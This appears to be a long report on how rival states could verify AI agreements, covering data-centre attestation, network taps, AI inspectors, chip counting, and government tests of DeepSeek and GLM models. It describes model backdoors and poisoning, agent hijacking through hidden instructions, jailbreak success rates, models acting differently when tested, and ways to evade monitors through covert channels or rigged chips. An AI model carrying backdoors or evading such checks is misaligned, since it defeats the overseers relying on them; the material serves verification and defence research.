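Inspectors could hash the approved software and check at their next visit that the hash still matches. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device inside the drone that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. But B could keep a clean copy of the software for the device to hash while the drone runs another version. A would need proof that the hash came from the software in use. Attestation tries to solve the same problem in data centres.

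He also considers a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals a computer gives off. The sensor would learn the normal pattern and report any change. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But the signals also change as circuits wear out, or near power lines and jamming equipment. Nobody has yet shown that the method would work for neural networks. If B replaced only the weights, the same program would multiply different numbers, and the pattern might hardly change.

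Harack and colleagues describe a more complete procedure, which depends on a chip that doesn't exist yet:

1. Both states watch in a guarded facility as B loads the approved model into the weapon.
2. The weapon encrypts the model with a key that never leaves its chip, so that A can't steal the model if it captures the weapon.
3. Inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted model.
4. Later, they compare it with the fingerprint in the same weapon, or in its wreckage.

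They think this might be possible after several years of work, but call that a very rough estimate. As in the data centre, a matching fingerprint would not rule out a backdoor that was already in the original model.

#### Licensed chips and stored records

A chip could also be designed to run only licensed models. Changing the model would invalidate B's licence. But whoever issues the licences could ground B's drones by refusing to renew their licences. Harack and colleagues discuss sharing the power to issue licences among several parties. If all of them have to agree, each has a veto, and an enemy could block every new licence by destroying one party's key. Reliable licensing systems for chips don't exist yet.

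In a stricter version, the chip would only ever accept one model. That would solve the update problem by preventing updates altogether, but armed forces would find this hard to accept because they often need to change their software.

B could instead keep a record of what its weapons did. The drone, or a military base, would store the sensor data and the orders, and B would send A commitments to these records at the time. B could combine the commitments so that A couldn't count its drones. Neutral experts would examine the records, perhaps years later, and decide whether B had followed the rules. According to Harack and colleagues, this needs no speculative technology, although a drone that operates for months might not be able to store everything. They doubt that states would accept it, because the experts would learn a lot about B's operations, equipment and personnel.

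#### Why the prospects are so poor

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today but are far more hopeful about data centres. Secrecy explains most of the difference. Almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it, so an inspection that satisfies one country could make the other's weapons less useful.

The rules themselves are another obstacle. A program can check which model is loaded, but it is much harder to write one that decides whether a strike complied with the laws of war. Most discussions between governments have also moved towards weaker arrangements, in which each state interprets the rules for itself and shows outsiders very little of how it applies them.

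More recent work gives little reason to raise the rating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and points instead to confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals tell each other more about what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

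## Can rivals share checking equipment without trusting each other or giving up secrets?

Many of the checks on a data centre end in a sealed facility where A's tests run on B's weights. Neither country will let the other take sole charge of making the facility's chips, writing its software or guarding its door.

A fears that B will rig the equipment to approve everything, while B fears that A will use it to steal the weights or learn military secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether B's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If it can't, A learns that the pattern would hide its tanks from the model. The sensors are also a risk, because someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it despite its security features.

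A also wants to keep its tests secret, because B could train a model to pass them if it saw them in advance. But B wants to read the tests first, in case one of them is about camouflage.

Nuclear inspectors solve a smaller version of this problem with information barriers, which are simple enough for both sides to understand. But a large AI model needs powerful chips, which nobody can inspect in the same way.

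### Why nobody can clear an advanced chip

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. An inspector could try to map it by photographing the top layer with a scanning microscope, stripping it off, and repeating the process for each layer below. Harack and colleagues aren't sure that this is feasible, and they know of no way to map such a chip without destroying it. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for the destroyed chip wouldn't prove that any other chip is clean.

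Random selection helps if B has to alter many chips to gain anything, but helps little if one is enough. Suppose B has altered one chip in a facility of 1,000, and that chip can copy unencrypted data from its neighbours. If A destroys 50 chips chosen at random, it has only a 5 per cent chance of picking the altered one.

A might not recognise the alteration even then. Cankaya cites researchers who tampered with a chip by changing its *dopants*, the impurities that give each part of the silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the tampering was almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

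Inspectors can reliably image some old chips with a single layer and large parts, but these are far too slow to run a modern AI model. A and B could also jointly supervise the design and manufacture of a new chip. That would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist. Getting enough of the new chips into use would also take years. Simpler devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months.

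Three designs for shared checking address this problem differently. To compare them, suppose one of B's million weekly jobs was a request to summarise a contract, and A wants to know whether the approved model handled it. Each design has a *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that must work as claimed for a check to be reliable.

### A data centre on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues propose two data centres whose hardware both countries have inspected and continue to monitor. One belongs to B. The other is in a third country, and A and B build and guard it together, so that nothing goes in or out unless both agree. A check on the contract job would work like this:

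1. B's data centre runs the job and makes commitments to the request, the answer, the weights and the code. Either the AI chips do this, using the features that support attestation, or separate devices on the network do. A receives the commitments, and B keeps the data.
2. When A asks about the job, B sends the data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. A sends its tests there in the same way.
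3. Both countries read the program that will process the data and the tests. Each can keep its own secrets hidden from the other, and B can refuse a test.
4. The computers hash B's data, compare the result with the earlier commitments and run A's tests.
5. Both countries receive the verdict, such as "compliant", and nothing else.

The neutral data centre could use two keys, one from each country, to encrypt everything that leaves it, so that neither country could read a stolen copy alone. Each country might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

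If the verdict is unclear, a human assessor could examine the data, but nobody can wipe a person's memory afterwards. Harack and colleagues would let the assessor send out only a yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both countries could see from far away. After seeing the most sensitive data, the assessor might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable except in a serious dispute.

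The two countries would probably argue most about the hidden tests. A could declare what each test is for and commit to its contents before B reveals how it will check them. B might then replace some of A's secret questions with public ones on the same subject. If the results changed sharply, A's description would probably be false. B could use each check only once, because A would prepare for it the next time.

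Neither country owns the building at a neutral data centre, but both still depend on the chips' security features to keep A's tests and B's weights apart on the same machine. If an American company makes the chips, the Chinese government has to trust that company. Researchers have already broken this kind of protection on machines they could physically reach, so the guards would matter a great deal. B's own data centre can manage without these features, because network devices can make the commitments instead.

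The design also can't by itself verify a job in which an agent used an outside tool such as the internet, because the tool could carry data in or out. The design could verify the contract summary, but not if the agent had looked up the other company online.

Harack and colleagues think construction of such a data centre could begin immediately. They also say that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether the data centre is possible.

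#### A friendly demonstration

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried a small version of this kind of test with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They put a model and a set of questions into a protected area of one computer. The evaluator could get its results without seeing the model's weights, and the developer could not see the questions. However, the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the questions were also public.

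Everyone involved also wanted the demonstration to succeed. Nobody had rigged the chips, attacked the machine or tried to smuggle a secret out with the results. A British agency and an American company have much less to fear from each other than two rival states do. The demonstration is good evidence that software can keep two sets of secrets apart when both sides cooperate. Verification between rival states would need the same result with a leading model, on chips that one side suspects, in a building that the other side's intelligence service is trying to get into.

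### Six kinds of evidence

In their working paper for the think tank RAND, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Once complete, each should be able to verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
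- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A and B could fit some kinds of taps and sensors to chips that neither of them trusts. The sensors can't pick out the contract job, but they can help show whether the jobs B declared account for everything its chips did. With invented numbers, a check could go as follows:

1. A power meter records that a hall of 10,000 chips drew 7 megawatts for an hour.
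2. B declares the jobs that ran during that hour, including the contract job.
3. A small cluster of computers that both countries guard reruns parts of some jobs, to see whether B described them accurately.
4. The cluster estimates that the declared jobs should have drawn 6.3 megawatts.
5. A learns that 0.7 megawatts are unexplained, which is what 1,000 chips draw at 700 watts each.

If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent of the hall's power, B could hide about 500 chips within that margin. The contract job is checked properly only if the cluster happens to rerun it.

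A could then turn to whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. Baker and colleagues note that the success of these methods depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A secret shared by 500 people then has about a 99 per cent chance of coming out, while one shared by ten has less than a 10 per cent chance. These methods are therefore less likely to expose a backdoor, which a small team could plant, than a hidden data centre, which takes many people to build. B could also keep the small team away from A's interviewers.

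#### What a second check adds

Suppose one check misses a violation 20 per cent of the time and another misses it 5 per cent. If the checks are independent, both miss it only 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). This is a strong argument for using several layers, and Harack and colleagues also recommend running different checks in parallel.

But multiplying the miss rates works only if the two checks fail independently. Suppose that, of the 5 per cent of violations the better check misses, B hides four-fifths by falsifying a record that both checks use. Together the checks then miss at least 4 per cent of violations, hardly fewer than the better check misses alone.

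The six layers share some weaknesses. Data from the taps and the sensors may go to the same guarded cluster for analysis, so B could defeat both layers by rigging the cluster. A small, loyal team could keep its secret from both interviewers and whistleblower programmes. B will also look for a method that gets past every layer, such as a backdoor in the approved model, which taps and sensors can't detect.

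### No chip that both sides trust

Cankaya recommends giving up the search for a powerful processor that rival states can both trust. In his design, each country trusts only processors made and assembled at home, and only software that was written at home or can be formally proven correct.

Both countries need to inspect only a few simple parts that contain no computer logic. An *optical splitter*, for example, copies the light in one glass fibre into two others. The simplest type consists of fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope. A *data diode* lets light through in only one direction. Either country could remove one of these parts without warning and take it to a laboratory.

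The contract job would go through this system as follows:

1. A's tap on the network cable receives the request and the answer as part of a stream that also contains everything else on the cable. It hashes the stream in pieces, without working out where one file ends and the next begins.
2. The hashes leave through a splitter, so B receives exactly what the tap sends and can check it. B's own device then sends the hashes on to A at irregular times, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the tap confirm that B has changed nothing.
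3. Later, A names a set of hashes that B has labelled as a finished request. The challenge passes through a data diode into an auditing room inside B's data centre.
4. B supplies the original traffic and the settings of the job. Splitters send identical copies to three small clusters, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each cluster reassembles the job, checks the hashes, reruns the model and decides whether the job complied with the rules.
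6. If all three agree, the verdict leaves by a link that both countries monitor. When there is no problem, it could consist only of the hashes that A named.

If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room except the fact that they disagree, which leads to an investigation.

B's weights never have to leave its premises, even in encrypted form, which is an advantage over the neutral data centre. But the clusters still need fast AI chips to rerun the model, and nobody can inspect those chips. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster in two. A small, simple computer gives the job's inputs to a fast chip but withholds the answer that B recorded, so a chip rigged by B can't just copy it. The chip returns its own answer, and the simple computer compares it with the recorded one.

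B might get around this by hiding the expected answer in the job's inputs, which it supplies, where a rigged chip could read it. Using different makes of chip in the three clusters would make this harder.

#### How much can leak

The auditing room might hold only three racks of computers, so the two countries could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre. They would need to, because A's equipment in the room handles B's weights and private data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A could deliberately leak one bit by making its cluster disagree with the others, so the agreement would need to limit how often its cluster may disagree.

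Cankaya is less strict about B's ordinary servers, where the worry is that B will use them secretly. He thinks keeping hidden signals below thousands of bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, B would need about 35 years to smuggle in a forbidden model of 140 gigabytes. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text per second, which is enough for a secret conversation with the approved model. Cankaya leaves open how much B could achieve through such a channel.

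Many states would also find it hard to meet the requirement for home-made processors. The simple computers don't need the most advanced chips, but a country with no chip industry would have to trust chips made by an ally.

Some of the equipment has precedents. The company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But unlike rival countries, it doesn't have to assume that a foreign government built the devices or that another one owns the building.

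#### What each design depends on

| Design | Trusted computing base | Not yet built or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues: neutral data centre | Its AI chips and their makers, the shared software, and the joint guards and sensors | The data centre itself; network devices that make trustworthy commitments; good enough tests; protection against the most capable states |
| Baker and colleagues: chip features | The AI chips and their suppliers | Thoroughly vetted open designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
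| Baker and colleagues: network taps | The taps and the guarded cluster | Suitable taps; a way to show from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
| Baker and colleagues: sensors | The sensors, the guarded cluster and the program that predicts power use | Accurate predictions; ways to spot jobs designed to fool a partial rerun; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Cankaya: separate clusters | Each country's own simple computers and software, the optical parts, and the guards | A hardwired filter for hidden messages in network traffic; mass-produced power-line filters; a safe way to install and power the equipment |

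The table omits the whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work because they depend mainly on people. Cankaya hasn't settled where A's end of the link should be. If that end is far away, B might interfere with the cable, and if it is inside B's data centre, A needs a secure room there.

### An AI model as the inspector

Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of jobs a day. People can't read that many records, and B wouldn't want them to. An AI model could read them in the auditing room and report only a verdict. The two countries could then wipe the model's memory, whereas a human assessor would remember some of what they had read.

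Some checks, such as comparing a hash with a list of approved systems, need only an ordinary program. A model would be useful for judgements, such as whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud. Cankaya describes early work by Hausenloy and Li, who gave Anthropic's model Claude readings of chips' power use, memory, clock speed and temperature. Claude used them to judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. In another project, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

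Limiting the inspector to four possible answers limits what it can leak. Each answer carries at most two bits, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 128 answers, and stealing the weights would take too many to be practical. But A could learn from a single answer whether B's model recognises A's camouflage.

An AI inspector needs checking too. Like the screening model in the invented example, it could have a backdoor in its weights, software or scaffolding, and B writes many of the records that could trigger one. If A trained the inspector, B also has reason to worry. Using a model from a third country adds another government that could have tampered with it.

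A and B could each use their own inspector model and investigate whenever the two disagree. B would then have to fool A's inspector as well as its own. But inspectors without backdoors also disagree about difficult cases. If they disagreed on 1 per cent of 3,000 jobs sampled each week, the countries would have 30 disagreements to investigate, and B could hide a real violation among them. Both inspectors might also have learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web pages.

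Cankaya requires only that the AI inspector catch enough violations without too many false alarms. He lists resistance to hostile instructions as an open problem. It is also unclear whether progress in AI will help the inspector as much as it helps the systems it inspects. For now, it would be safer to have the inspector flag jobs for a closer look, add a random sample, and leave the final decision to people or simple programs.

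### Backdoors in the checking tools

Equipment that two countries build together can still contain a backdoor, because each would send engineers who understand the design well enough to hide one. A tap also creates a new route into B's data centre. Harack and colleagues warn that even the United States and China could overlook a flaw if they developed the tools in private, whether alone or together. They suggest publishing the designs and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a serious weakness.

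Publication is useful only if people act on what it reveals. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have held a secret that let them predict its output. Some companies kept using it until 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency had planted a backdoor. NIST then advised against the method and later withdrew it.

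Verification also needs random numbers to choose which jobs A will check. If B could predict them, it could keep its forbidden jobs out of the sample. A and B don't need to rely on a shared generator here. Once B has committed to its jobs, each country picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Then both reveal their numbers and add them together to select the sample. Neither can steer the result, as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as a failed check.

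For more complicated tools, separate versions are safer than one shared version, which could put the same backdoor everywhere. Cankaya therefore wants the three clusters to use different suppliers and have little code in common. But they must all follow the same specification to reach the same verdict. If B's negotiators get a loophole into the specification, all three clusters will have it, even if the teams that build them are honest.

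### Counting chips instead

Since much of this equipment doesn't exist, states could rely on cruder methods, such as counting chips, watching the power supply and switching machines off.

This is more practical than it may sound. Harack and colleagues point out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is. Inspectors can count the hardware by walking through, and they are very unlikely to see important secrets. They could identify each chip by sticking glitter to it and photographing the pattern, which would be hard to copy.

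Some rules can be checked with little more than this. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and B has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. B would need about 290 days to reach the limit. If inspectors make sure 9,000 of the chips stay off, B would need almost eight years. A doesn't have to trust any of B's software to work this out.

The more elaborate designs also need a reliable count, because a tap can't monitor a data centre that A doesn't know about.

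But a count leaves several claims unchecked:

- that the chips are running the approved model
- that they are answering requests, not training something new
- that nobody is using the model for a forbidden purpose
- that the model and the software around it have no backdoor

According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed electricity readings from inside a data centre can't yet show reliably what kind of work the chips are doing. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the share of computing that goes into training, won't be enough to catch secret violations.

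The gap is largest for models that B has already trained. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight, can fit on a single modern AI chip. Inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of B's 10,000 chips and still miss ten that could each run a forbidden model. Switching everything off would stop them all, but it would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use the same machines, and B is unlikely to accept it outside an emergency.

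Counting B's chips doesn't help a country that runs B's model on its own hardware, because any backdoor would be in the file it has already downloaded.

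## What have governments done about rivals' AI so far?

Governments have mostly either banned rivals' AI from official use or let people use it unchecked. Some have tested it, but none appears to have published results from a search for backdoors in a rival's leading model.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an assessment of the risks of using adversaries' AI, including "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". It gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST.

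In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. It found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

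These results matter to anyone who uses the models, but they don't show whether the models have backdoors. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails or websites. Anyone can exploit that weakness, and testers can find it by trying such attacks. A model could resist all of them and still have a backdoor that only its author can trigger. The findings CAISI announced don't mention backdoors, despite the plan's instruction.

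CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered only ability and cost. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, partly because it used some tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. A government can evidently check a rival's claims about how good a model is, at least when the weights are public.

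CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes more on security, with tests in a simulated office where an agent handled emails, calendar entries and documents, any of which could contain an attack. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automatic system kept adapting its attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but not for as long as closed American models. This favourable result is some evidence that CAISI, though part of a government that promotes American AI, does not simply design its tests to make Chinese models look bad.

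The set-up was also sensible. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not recognise the testers and give them a different model. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was running properly. But converting a model to lower precision can activate a backdoor, and a company that runs a 4-bit copy would be using a version that CAISI did not test.

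CAISI had the weights on its own machines, so it could also have tried a backdoor scanner, but the tests it describes don't include one. A clean scan would have been weak evidence that there was no backdoor, since published scanner tests have used much smaller models.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that a Chinese model behaves worse when prompts include politically sensitive details came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, in November 2025. Its researchers took 50 programming tasks and made 121 variations of each by adding details about the customer or purpose, such as a location in Tibet. They gave each of the resulting 6,050 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 five times. They ran the model's public weights themselves, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the answers. They also tested several other models for comparison.

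When prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote had security flaws. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike described this rise, about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, as an increase of almost 50 per cent.

In one example, R1 was asked to build an app for a Uyghur community group and left out checks on who was logged in, which exposed users' data. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. R1 also refused about 45 per cent of requests for software connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it wrote a plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing.

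#### How strong is the number?

If the researchers tried each variation on every task, the Tibet figure comes from 250 programs, 68 of them flawed. A model that ignored the description and always had a 19 per cent flaw rate would produce 68 or more flawed programs in about one of every 1,000 sets of 250. But with 121 variations, there is about an 11 per cent chance that at least one would have a flaw rate this high by luck. CrowdStrike reported problems with several sensitive subjects, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The true effect of mentioning Tibet could still be smaller than eight percentage points, because the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly due to chance.

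#### Why it doesn't show intent

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggested that the insecure code might be an unintended side effect of political training. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects, and the model could then have carried that reaction over to programming. Other researchers have found spillover in the opposite direction, where models trained on insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

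Earlier CrowdStrike results, which the Washington Post reported in September 2025, support an innocent explanation. The flaw rate for industrial control software rose from 22.8 per cent to 42.1 per cent when the customer was the Islamic State, a group that many governments besides China's oppose. R1 may write worse code for any customer it associates with trouble, or its training data may contain worse code near such names.

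The weakness of the effect also suggests that it wasn't deliberate. The backdoors in the TrojAI language-model contest worked more than 95 per cent of the time, whereas in most of CrowdStrike's Tibet tests, R1 wrote a program without the flaws the company was counting. An attacker would find it hard to rely on a backdoor that failed so often. But a state that wanted deniability might prefer a weak effect, so a deliberate backdoor is still possible.

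DeepSeek's training data would be better evidence. The result would look like an accident if investigators found only political training, but an accident would be hard to believe if they found thousands of examples that paired Tibet with deliberately flawed code. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not this data.

If R1 writes less secure programs for a Tibetan organisation, it is a poor choice for that organisation whether or not anyone intended this. Evidence of intent matters to a government that wants to accuse DeepSeek or Beijing of planting a backdoor.

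### Bans on government use

The bans on DeepSeek began before CAISI or CrowdStrike had published any results. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, within days of R1's release, and Texas banned it from state government devices the same month. In December 2025 a defence law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

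Other countries acted just as quickly. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices after officials assessed the security risk as unacceptable. The main public concerns were how much data DeepSeek collects and whether the Chinese government could force the company to hand it over. These concerns didn't depend on finding a backdoor, because DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China.

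In July 2025, the Czech Republic's cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's apps and online services, but exempted open models that organisations could review and run locally without contacting the company's servers. This approach deals well with the risk of data being sent to China, but not with the risk of a backdoor in the weights.

Most businesses in these countries remained free to use the models. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that the United States does not restrict its own open-source models and has encouraged companies to release them. The US government has kept DeepSeek out of its most sensitive offices but has let most other users take the risk.

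US checks on AI purchases may become more systematic. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit behind the small GPT-2 demonstration. OpenMined's methods could help if a developer refused to hand over its model's weights, but neither agreement amounts to a backdoor test of a Chinese model.

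### China's complaint about Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include tracking features. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and switching them off remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents but published no technical evidence.

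Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote an article arguing that such a feature would also help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages and turned out to have security flaws.

The regulator was right about the lawmakers, since a bill introduced in May 2025 would have required exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia's denial can't be confirmed either, because nobody knows how to inspect such a complicated chip completely.

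Both governments also had commercial motives. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again only about two weeks before the summons. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation was useful to it whether or not its officials believed the H20 contained a backdoor.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The next month, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. By November 2026, the more powerful H200 was the best chip Chinese buyers could get under approved export licences. Udinmwen quotes Bessent as saying there was "a paucity of orders", which Bessent linked to China's efforts to build its own chips.

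The dispute also shows that a verification tool can itself raise suspicion. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. American officials could use it to catch smugglers, but Chinese officials might see it as the tracking feature their regulator had warned about. Plans to monitor AI agreements through features inside chips would face the same problem.

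#### American models and agents

China has had less need to ban American chatbots from government offices because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their models there, and companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must register them and follow content rules. The American government has also sometimes limited access. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a June 2026 order that restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The government later lifted the controls on one, Fable 5, but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

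As a result, American experts can download many of China's best models and study them for as long as they like, but Chinese experts can't download the weights of America's leading closed models. Even if Chinese experts obtained access over a network, they could only ask the models questions.

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had also warned state agencies and banks against installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent program by an Austrian developer, on office computers. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, but a code review could not cover everything the agent might later do, because it can open files, send messages and add new tools.

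### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting stalled because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). A few days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

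At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and continue the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but the ministry kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

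The announcements left out most of the details that would make the channel useful. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each country would have to tell the other. For example, if American experts found a backdoor trigger in a Chinese model used by hospitals in both countries, the agreement wouldn't clearly require them to report it.

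In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says that the United States is leading by at least a year and that he doesn't intend to open American AI to China ("I'm not looking to open it up"). Without such access, the channel can still help in an emergency, but it can't confirm what either country is running, because each learns only what the other decides to report.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)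 reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome since. Bessent planned to compare testing methods, which doesn't involve letting either country test the other's models.

### Can technical proof come before political trust?

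In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments are wrong to wait until they trust each other before cooperating. Cold War rivals used seismic sensors, satellites and inspections because they didn't trust each other. AI developers could likewise keep records that nobody can secretly alter, showing which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

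Dong objects to the way American institutions currently set the standards and decide who gets access to the most capable models. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders can't verify. Dong therefore wants scientists from both countries and elsewhere to decide together what to test and how to protect trade secrets.

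This is a good argument against waiting for rivals to become friends, but Dong is somewhat optimistic about the technology. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights. That is true for some computations, but zero-knowledge proofs are still very slow for large models, and a model with a backdoor can pass them. Dong does accept that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that verification can't remove disputes over what the limits should be.

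MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington, make a much less ambitious proposal, in which the two governments would hold regular technical exchanges about cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and unreliable models. Neither government would promise to restrain its AI in return for a concession from the other. The governments would consider limits on AI only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust, which is roughly the order Dong rejects.

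MacCarthy and Schonander cite other American experts who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the governments define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a rule would require a way to check that developers had complied.

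The disagreement is partly about whether one country's restraint has to depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "parallel" approach, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons. They cite Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both countries already want to follow such a rule, neither needs much proof that the other is following it.

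That works for measures that protect the country adopting them, such as testing a model before connecting it to its own power grid. It works less well when breaking a rule brings an advantage. If letting AI authorise attacks would help a military react faster, it might be tempted to allow this in a crisis, whatever its leader had said in Shenzhen. The other country would then want evidence that the rule was being followed, and the two governments haven't agreed on any way to provide it.
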